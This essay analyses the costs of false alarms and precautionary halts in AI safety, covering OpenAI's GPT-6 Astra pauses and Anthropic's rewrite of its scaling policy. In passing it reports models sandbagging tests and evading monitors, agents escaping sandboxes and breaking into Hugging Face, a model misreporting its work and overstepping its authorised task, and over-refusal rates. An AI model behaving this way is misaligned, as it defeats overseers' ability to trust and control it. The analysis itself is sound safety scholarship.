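### A stricter test with worse alarms

The developer has to estimate p from tests, and a test that misses few dangerous models usually raises many false alarms. The table compares two tests on 100,000 hypothetical models, 1% of which are dangerous. The first test catches 99% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. The second, stricter test catches 99.9% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 60% of the safe ones.

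| | Ordinary test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 990 | 999 |
| Dangerous models missed | 10 | 1 |
| Safe models flagged | 19,800 | 59,400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The stricter test catches nine more dangerous models but also flags 39,600 more safe ones, which is 4,400 false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught. It is worth using only if missing a dangerous model does more than 4,400 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true if the model might help someone start a pandemic, but it is very unlikely if the hazard is that the model flatters its users.

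If missing a hazard does 99 times as much harm as halting a safe model, halting all the models would do exactly as much harm as halting none. Compared with either policy, the ordinary test reduces the harm by 79%, and the stricter test reduces it by only 40%.

The table doesn't account for how people respond to the alarms. Under the stricter test, the people handling them would see about sixty false alarms for every real one, and could be right 98% of the time by dismissing them all unread. In experiments published in 1995, the psychologist James Bliss and his colleagues found that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true. Anthropic's reviewers may have been doing something similar when they dismissed some correct flags on training environments.

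The stricter test loses its advantage if its many false alarms lead staff to dismiss just one real alarm in a hundred. It would then stop 98.9% of dangerous models, slightly fewer than the ordinary test with attentive staff.

Serious misbehaviour in everyday use is much rarer than one case in a hundred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that also covers the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, describes a simulation in which Sol took on 50,319 coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI flagged 42 of them, about one in 1,200, for misaligned behaviour at severity level three or above. Even if all 42 flags were correct, a monitor that caught 99% of such cases and flagged 1% of the harmless tasks would raise mostly false alarms, about 92% of the total.

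Checking each alarm with a second test helps. If the second test is as accurate as the ordinary one but makes different mistakes, about 20% of the alarms it confirms will be correct, and the two tests together will still catch 98% of the dangerous models. OpenAI's staged monitoring works on this principle.

The arithmetic also assumes that dangerous models don't deliberately underperform on tests. Collman and colleagues point out that a capable model could do this, which makes a test result only a lower bound on its abilities. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to underperform in tests without being detected. A test that catches 99% of today's dangerous models may do far worse on a model that hides its abilities.

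### Trial without error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that requiring new things to be shown safe before anyone tries them would make people less safe. He called this rule "trial without error."

He starts his argument by observing that the same things bring both safety and danger. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the week. Forbidding every activity that carries some danger therefore also removes a good deal of protection.

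People mostly learn which dangers are real by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If a regulator bans a trial because its safety is unproven, the trial cannot produce that proof or any lessons that would make the next attempt safer.

Finally, delay also harms people, but officials don't hear from them. Newspapers can name the patients hurt by a harmful drug, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug that arrives three years late never know that it could have saved them. Officials therefore underestimate C in the decision rule and set the threshold too low.

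Wildavsky favored resilience, his term for the ability to notice harm and recover from it, over anticipation, which means trying to prevent harm. He accepted that anticipation works well when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it, but he thought they usually can't.

His argument applies quite directly to AI models that find security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found two previously unknown flaws while attempting a test based on V8, which runs web page code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI was reporting them to V8's maintainers. If OpenAI had refused to run Astra until someone proved it safe, both flaws would have stayed open for an attacker to find.

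### When the first error can't be undone

The best answer to Wildavsky is that some errors leave nobody able to learn from them. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 1980 essay on nuclear power that trial and error makes sense only if the errors are likely to be small and people can quickly recognise and correct them. A society would learn from an engineered pandemic, as it can from a badly designed toaster, but the pandemic would do too much harm to justify learning that way.

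It can also be worth giving something up to wait. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A land developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it. If better information is on the way, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for somebody who doesn't mind taking risks.

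Suppose releasing a model gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Releasing it now is worth 4.5 on average, so a developer choosing only between releasing it now and never releasing it should release it. Now suppose the developer could wait a month, at a loss of 2, and learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 7.5 on average, because the developer still gains the 10 in 95% of cases and avoids the loss of 100.

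Two changes to the example would support Wildavsky's position. If the month of waiting reveals nothing, the developer loses 2 for no benefit. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, releasing it now would be worth 8.5, more than waiting.

The case for waiting is clearest when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed a downloadable model in July 2025 for more safety tests, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. After a short wait, OpenAI released its open models the following month. Theft of a model's weights is just as permanent, so it makes sense to tighten security before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

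A company can more easily withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI began withdrawing its over-flattering update to GPT-4o after three days. But withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. Trial and error is therefore a suitable way to deal with faults that do a little harm to each user and soon become obvious, such as flattery or needless refusals, but a very bad way to deal with models that help people make biological weapons.

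Training and testing are reversible only while the model stays inside its sandbox and somebody is watching, even though the developer can stop them whenever it likes. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which was too slow to pass Goodin's test of quick recognition.

Most halts are reversible too, which is a good reason to prefer one when the evidence is unclear, but a halt still needs a purpose. While OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Wildavsky might have approved, since small trials produce information while errors still do little harm.

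### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. Because of this doubt, it paused some of the work, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, restricted Astra's network and tool access, and strengthened protection of its weights, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

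A rule of evidence has to specify who must prove the point and how strong the proof must be. The wording "cannot rule out" puts the burden on whoever thinks the model is not dangerous, but it doesn't specify how strong their proof must be. Taken literally, it requires certainty, which no test can provide about whether a model lacks an ability. OpenAI must accept less than certainty, since it placed the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical, but it hasn't published how much doubt it accepts.

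Acting on doubt puts safeguards in place sooner. The extra controls had been in force for more than three weeks when OpenAI concluded, in its post of 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. Anthropic had followed the same reasoning in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to a model before establishing that the model needed them.

Even the September conclusion required judgment, because one route to the Critical level is breaking into "many" hardened systems, and someone who read "many" more strictly could have asked for more evidence. In OpenAI's own trials, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges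 that involved attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Acting on doubt leads to more false alarms as models improve, because old tests can no longer rule out a hazard. OpenAI gives its models 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons and compares their scores with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused or avoided many of the questions. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also reports a score that counts every such response as correct. That score was 90%, so the scoring rule alone moved Astra from below the baseline to above it. OpenAI thinks models may have outgrown this test and is considering retiring it.

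Harder tests can still produce reassuring results. On four prediction tasks that stand in for designing dangerous new biological agents, Astra scored below every threshold OpenAI had set for the Critical level. On a task about how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set three of the four thresholds using a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the method preliminary. It can clear a model this way only because it decided in advance what score would be worrying.

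A false alarm about Astra would have been tolerable. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with extra safeguards and restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities, so a mistaken designation would have caused some inconvenience and delayed the release by some weeks without stopping it. It would have been much harder to justify a rule that required cancellation whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a hazard. Later tests supported the initial suspicion, so Astra's case does not show how often such suspicions are wrong.

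Other companies can decide differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's August pause came days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies may have had different evidence, safeguards or tolerance for risk, but neither has published enough for an outsider to tell which. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason both to look careful and to keep releasing models.

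### Who pays for a false alarm

The false alarms discussed so far mainly harmed the developer. After a release, they harm users whose legitimate requests the safeguards refuse or interrupt. People in the industry call this over-blocking. OpenAI's system card gives unusually detailed figures for biology and cybersecurity. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran some of the biology tests.

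| | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology requests refused, SecureBio's test | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests refused, SecureBio's test | 1% | 4.7% |
| Harmless biology requests refused, OpenAI's test | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Demonstration attacks completed, ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Demonstration attacks completed, trusted access | 90% | 92% |
| Security testing tasks completed, ordinary access | 8% | 7.4% |
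| Security testing tasks completed, trusted access | 66% | 76.9% |

In SecureBio's test, Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as GPT‑5.6 Sol and refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand were harmful, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional harmful one it stopped. That seems worthwhile to me, because a student who has to use a textbook instead loses a few minutes, while a usable step towards a biological weapon could lead to thousands of deaths. SecureBio cautions, though, that the answers models give vary a lot in risk, and many of the extra refusals of harmful requests may have prevented very little.

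Tolerating no missed hazard does more harm in cybersecurity, because defenders often have to demonstrate an attack to learn whether a flaw is serious. With ordinary access, Astra almost never completes such a demonstration. Verified defenders can apply for trusted access, under which it completes nearly all of them. Verification lowers the chance that a request is malicious, so OpenAI can allow more without changing its tolerance for risk. Honest researchers who cannot get verified or are still waiting for access remain restricted.

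OpenAI's monitoring can also pause legitimate work unrelated to security, especially when an agent has been running for long. Users of ChatGPT or its coding tool may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. It has not published how often the monitoring interrupts harmless tasks.

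On ordinary sensitive topics, OpenAI reports the opposite trend, with Astra handling harmful requests more safely than earlier models and also refusing fewer harmless ones. A better model can therefore be safer without refusing more harmless requests. The company also warns that some of the high safety scores of GPT‑6 Luna, its smallest new model, may come from a tendency to refuse more of everything. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful answers.

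Anthropic has provided less information. When Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, it passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model without telling users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users each time this happened. Anthropic said the restriction did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, but gave no rate. The restriction was only partly a safety measure, since Anthropic's reasons included national security and a ban on using its models to build competing systems.

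The worst feature of that safeguard was that it did not notify users. They could not complain about false alarms they never saw, so Anthropic would have lost one of its easiest ways of finding out that it was blocking the wrong people.

### Two halts in September

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that look alike in the headlines and fit the decision rule quite differently.

| | The pause | The shelved release |
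|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI stopped | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | The October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra |
| Evidence | An agent in training got around internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot | Tests found more deception than in the previous model, and work beyond what the user had authorised |
| Main hazard | Damage to outsiders during training or testing | Harm to users and their systems |
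| Length | 11 days | Open-ended |

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) traces the pause to the agent that reached the chatbot. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) instead stresses that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Both could have influenced the decision. The distinction matters because a single escape from one faulty network is weaker evidence of a general problem than a series of incidents over several months.

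For the pause, p should be the chance that continued training would have led to a serious escape before OpenAI repaired its defences. The chatbot incident shows that an escape was possible, but a sensible estimate of p also requires knowing how many runs stayed inside their sandboxes and how many other routes out remained. L would be the damage from another attack like the one on Hugging Face, or a worse one, and C would be 11 days of lost research, including safety research. The public accounts give none of these figures.

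OpenAI also seems to be less strict in practice than on paper. Its 30-minute rule covers only the most serious alerts, and the training run of 20 September stopped about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI may not have classed this alert among the most serious. If it did, the staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

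Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. OpenAI had seen these failures but did not know how often they would happen in customers' hands or how much damage they would do. A formula that sorts models into "safe" and "dangerous" is poorly suited to this uncertainty. The company would need to estimate the failure rate, the distribution of harms from trivial to severe, and the number of tasks people would give the model.

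The halt probably did users little harm, since they could keep using the existing GPT‑6 Astra, but they went without a model that Mint reports was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that everything in safety and alignment involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI has not published the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

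Collman and colleagues want developers to put numbers on such risks, even if the numbers are guesses, and they cite NASA as an organisation that does, though it is a mixed example. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. If losing a shuttle is 999 times as bad as a needless delay, NASA should halt the launch under the engineers' estimate but go ahead under the managers'. Publishing a number would have revealed this disagreement, though it would not have settled it.

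A company that can't estimate p can still use the rule to calculate how high p must be to justify a pause. Suppose the 11-day pause cost OpenAI $100 million, and a serious escape would have cost everyone affected a total of $1 billion. The pause was then worth it if the chance of such an escape was above 9%. If the escape would have cost $10 billion, a 1% chance was enough. These sums are invented, but OpenAI must have a fair idea of what 11 days without training its best models cost.

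## How very low risk targets affected Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risk acceptably low. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment and rewrote the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long explanation the same day, giving his own views rather than Anthropic's. He described in detail, from inside an AI developer, how a very low risk target affects the people who have to meet it.

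Karnofsky is an interested party because he has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on this policy, and was defending a change he had pushed for over the previous year. But he was also criticising his own work, since he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. No outsider has interviewed the staff whose behaviour he describes, though Anthropic's documents support parts of his account.

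### The old promise

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before it could go further. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

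Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". In practice the goal was to eliminate risk, although "acceptable" suggests something more moderate. Karnofsky says that he and others chose the required safeguards by asking what would make the risk low in theory, and assumed that companies would object if they couldn't build those safeguards.

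The promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

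### Jailbreaks

The policy worked best against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. ASL-3 called for strong protection against jailbreaks that would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and stop dangerous exchanges.

Karnofsky thinks researchers gave this work priority largely because of the policy, but he puts more weight on how the policy helped people coordinate. Engineers have to build a classifier into the product without making it slow or expensive. Someone has to handle customers whose harmless questions it blocks, and decide who gets an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms have to run the same classifier. They all have other priorities and their own ideas about what is dangerous, so a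 public goal backed by the leadership avoided a lot of argument.

He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He claims that without something like the policy, some teams would not have cared about jailbreaks and would have left gaps in the safeguards. This is plausible but hard to check, because there is no obvious company to compare Anthropic with. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and some other companies have also built filters for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as another success of its policy.

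### Guarding the weights

ASL-3 also included a security standard, and Karnofsky reports mixed results from it. Anthropic built up its security faster, which he thinks was good. It concentrated on stopping thieves from copying model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so such a limit can make a theft take months instead of an afternoon, and somebody may notice in that time. With invented figures, a two-terabyte file leaving at one gigabyte an hour would take about 83 days to copy.

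A limit on outgoing data helps much less against an intruder who wants to tamper with training. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic spent too little on dull improvements that help against many kinds of attack. The company has since given such improvements higher priority. One goal in its new roadmap is to fix a long list of smaller weaknesses, and Anthropic (2026) records in the roadmap's change log that it postponed a more ambitious security project in May 2026 to speed this up.

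Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required protection against theft by a technically skilled employee who already had access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks meeting that requirement was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic could probably have met a looser reading without limiting outgoing data.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic settled the matter by amending a footnote. According to Anthropic, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence from the threats it covered, and the amendment excluded sophisticated insiders in general. The company activated ASL-3 the same month. The change may have matched what Anthropic had always meant, but a company about to miss its own standard would also make such a change.

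### The next level

Preparation for ASL-4 and beyond went worse. Under the old policy, the abilities that would have triggered these levels included substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme and dramatically accelerating AI research. The details had not yet been written, but staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from government-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach these abilities within two years.

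Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection that quickly unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect was similar. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that slow progress or a new law would solve the problem. The urgency that ASL-3 had produced was gone. Karnofsky draws an analogy to a runner, who will finish a race faster by trying to beat a personal best than by trying to beat the world record.

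If Karnofsky is right, a stricter target led to less useful safety work than an easier one. The target was out of reach for a company that meant to keep pace with its rivals, but it may not have been unreachable for every company. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with a report by the think tank RAND, which says that its SL5 security standard is "currently not possible", but according to Williams and Freund, the ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, one step lower. Karnofsky also leaves open that a company could reach the target by pausing.

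### Pressure on the verdict

If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop while everyone else carried on. Karnofsky says there was enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He has an interest in defending those decisions, though he mentioned the pressure despite having an interest in leaving it out.

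Pressure can bias a verdict without anyone lying. Suppose a test flags 80% of the models that actually exceed the risk threshold. A team that dreads a flag accepts a pass the first time, but repeats the test whenever it flags a model and clears the model if it passes the second run. If the two runs are independent, the team now catches only 64% of these models, yet each repeat looks like good scientific practice. The temptation to repeat the test grows with the consequences of a false alarm, which could halt a company's research for years.

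The closest thing to a public example came two weeks before the rewrite. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that the threshold required without declaring that the model had crossed it. The pressure Karnofsky described would lead to this outcome, but so would an honest belief that the model fell short.

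Karnofsky also feared something like goal displacement among staff who find a safeguard unreasonable, but he does not give an example.

### The grey zone

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, but it had not found that the risk was high. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Karnofsky calls this situation, in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, the grey zone.

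Anthropic explains why it can be hard either to confirm or to rule out that a model is dangerous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but a good score is far from proof that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Laboratory trials are more realistic, but they take so long that a stronger model is out before the results are ready. They are also bad at detecting rare successes. If a model enabled one novice in a hundred to complete a procedure that none could manage alone, a trial with 100 assisted novices would produce no successes 37% of the time.

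With ASL-3 the ambiguity did little harm, because Anthropic was able to implement the safeguards and could adopt them on suspicion. The higher levels depended on governments and rivals acting together, and Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade them. But the old policy told Anthropic to stop once it could not show that the risk was low, while a sceptical government will want evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic might pause alone for years before it had that evidence. Karnofsky expects that it would look deluded and encourage its competitors. He adds that a proposal to end the race without a winner is most credible when it comes from the company in the lead.

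This is a serious argument, although later events weaken one part of it. Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down much unilaterally because of a policy like this. Within seven months, OpenAI had paused some of its training twice. But both pauses were short and came after its agents had attacked another company, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer would pause for long when the evidence of danger is ambiguous.

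### The report of May 2025

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that collecting information for it from all over the company gave the team a much better idea of where the weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most.

The report also affected later decisions. When someone proposed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update. This testimony is useful even though it comes from one of the writers. These benefits didn't require a threat to halt, and Anthropic built much of the new policy around them.

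### What replaced the promise

The old policy set out what safety would require, publicly assessed Anthropic's risks, and gave staff goals to work towards. The rewrite separates these functions. The table shows how *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) divides Anthropic's own plans from what the company thinks every leading developer should do.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
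|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
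| Commit serious sabotage from a trusted position | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that it will not |
| Automate AI research, or double the pace of AI progress | Finish roadmap goals such as monitoring all critical development work; publish reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the CEO, and dangerous goals in the models |

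Anthropic says it cannot unilaterally commit to the right-hand column, but it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund consider this promise a valuable addition.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals. Karnofsky says that for each goal, Anthropic asked the people who would have to do the work whether they thought it was feasible, and also asked when the company might regret the promise.

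Risk Reports cover both the models Anthropic sells and those it uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Karnofsky expects them to be more honest than the old assessments, because a finding of high risk no longer triggers a halt. Yet the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is organised much like a safety case. Its eight numbered claims all point towards low risk or adequate analysis. It also discusses how the claims might be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

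Version 3.0 required outside review only when Anthropic had heavily redacted a report on an extremely capable model. Karnofsky says this is because suitable reviewers with no ties to the company are scarce, and because Anthropic could not easily answer an unreasonable reviewer in public without revealing secrets. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer.

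The other revisions were smaller. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, and that "doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. If AI normally advances ninefold in a year, by a measure combining computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would mean an advance of about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons.

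### Eight months of the roadmap

Outsiders can check the roadmap's log of changes. The table shows the status of the main goals as of 19 October 2026, in the company's own judgment.

| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Start unconventional security research projects | Done by April |
| Complete the first phase of those projects | Moved from 15 May to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Report on how data retention could improve safeguards | Done in March; no goal followed it |
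| Roadmap for policymakers | Done by July |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | Done in October, ahead of the January target |
| Uphold the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave | Partly done; retired |

The most impressive result came from an automated jailbreaking system, which Anthropic compared with people competing for rewards to defeat its biological-weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched the best human entry once and beat it the other 23 times. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes took weeks or months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the goal's original wording, in which the company expressed only "moderate confidence" of success. The goal was hard but turned out to be achievable, which is the kind of goal Karnofsky recommends.

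The constitution goal supports the new design less clearly. Anthropic ran an extra check on samples of its training data, found that it caught nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. This counts in the design's favour, because companies rarely drop a safety step because of evidence. But Anthropic also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and retiring the goal left the roadmap with no dated alignment goal.

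### The case against the rewrite

A promise to stop matters only when a company has strong reasons to continue, so it protects no one if the company can drop it as that time approaches. Karnofsky's own reasons make the timing of the policy change look bad. He argued against waiting until the last possible moment to change it, partly because that moment might come soon.

People had also relied on the promise, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects examples. When a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance. He says they also told him they were ready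 to pause if they could not withstand state-backed hackers.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted in the post, argues that commitments are most needed when conditions turn unfavourable. He says Anthropic used this commitment to dismiss its critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this, especially the effect on regulation. He conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff, including him, had shown poor judgment by making the commitments sound much firmer than they were.

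Karnofsky's defence is that the policy always allowed revisions, and that revising it took a year of hard work. Williams and Freund add that the escape clause made the promise conditional anyway. Mowshowitz has a good reply, which is that the old escape clause applied if somebody else had crossed a threshold first or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one.

Critics also think flexible goals invite motivated reasoning. Anthropic now sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact. Mowshowitz concludes in a companion post that the policy depends on trusting the company. He adds that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Chris Painter of METR worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

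Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but answers that rigid ones had produced it too. He is probably right, but Anthropic could have addressed the problem without dropping the halt, by letting someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have been difficult because there were so few suitable reviewers, though the company could have committed to helping create more, as Williams and Freund suggest.

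The last charge is that Anthropic gave in to competition. The company barely disputes this. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer stopped, careless ones would set the pace. I.M.J. McInnis, in a reply to Karnofsky that Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that Anthropic treats the lack of political will as something it cannot influence. McInnis argues that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years publicly dismissing a pause when he could have told people that one was possible and desirable.

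Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held to account for making the promise. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic broke its word openly and early than quietly just before a release. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the pledge only by falling behind or invoking the escape clause, and that a company planning to use the clause would have had a reason to play down the risk it was adding.

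### Bad design or competition

These explanations overlap, since competition is part of what made the goals unreachable, but they predict different things.

The timing is some evidence that Anthropic rewrote the policy because it was badly designed. Thomas recalls discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky says he began pushing for it that February, before Anthropic had activated ASL-3. The rewrite therefore did not start as a reaction to events in its final week, when, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to relax its limits on military use. But even the early drafts could have been a response to competition. The internal drafts and the board's minutes would show which argument came first and whether it changed as rivals caught up.

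Anthropic's choice of which commitments to drop is also weak evidence for the commercial explanation. A company repairing a bad design would remove the impossible commitments and keep those that were merely expensive. Anthropic's decision to keep ASL-3 fits that pattern. But it also stopped promising to write the affirmative case for models that can replace a junior researcher, even though it had already shown it could write a similar document. The evidence is weak because Risk Reports may cover much of the same ground.

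According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The threshold is close to the previous policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which would have required protection against state-backed hackers or a halt. But the previous policy judged individual models, so that requirement might not have applied yet.

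Once the halt was gone, Anthropic declared a threshold crossed on ambiguous evidence, as Karnofsky's theory predicts. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. The policy's threshold, a factor of two, was well inside that range. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which could also explain the declaration. A company in that position has legal reasons to disclose that it has crossed such a threshold, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

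Some disagreements remained after the threat of a halt was removed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, thinking that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already seemed to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR unpublished data and staff interviews, though co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company "redacted a lot" of the published report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If outside reviewers keep reaching such findings months before the company does, the threat of a halt was not the main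 source of bias.

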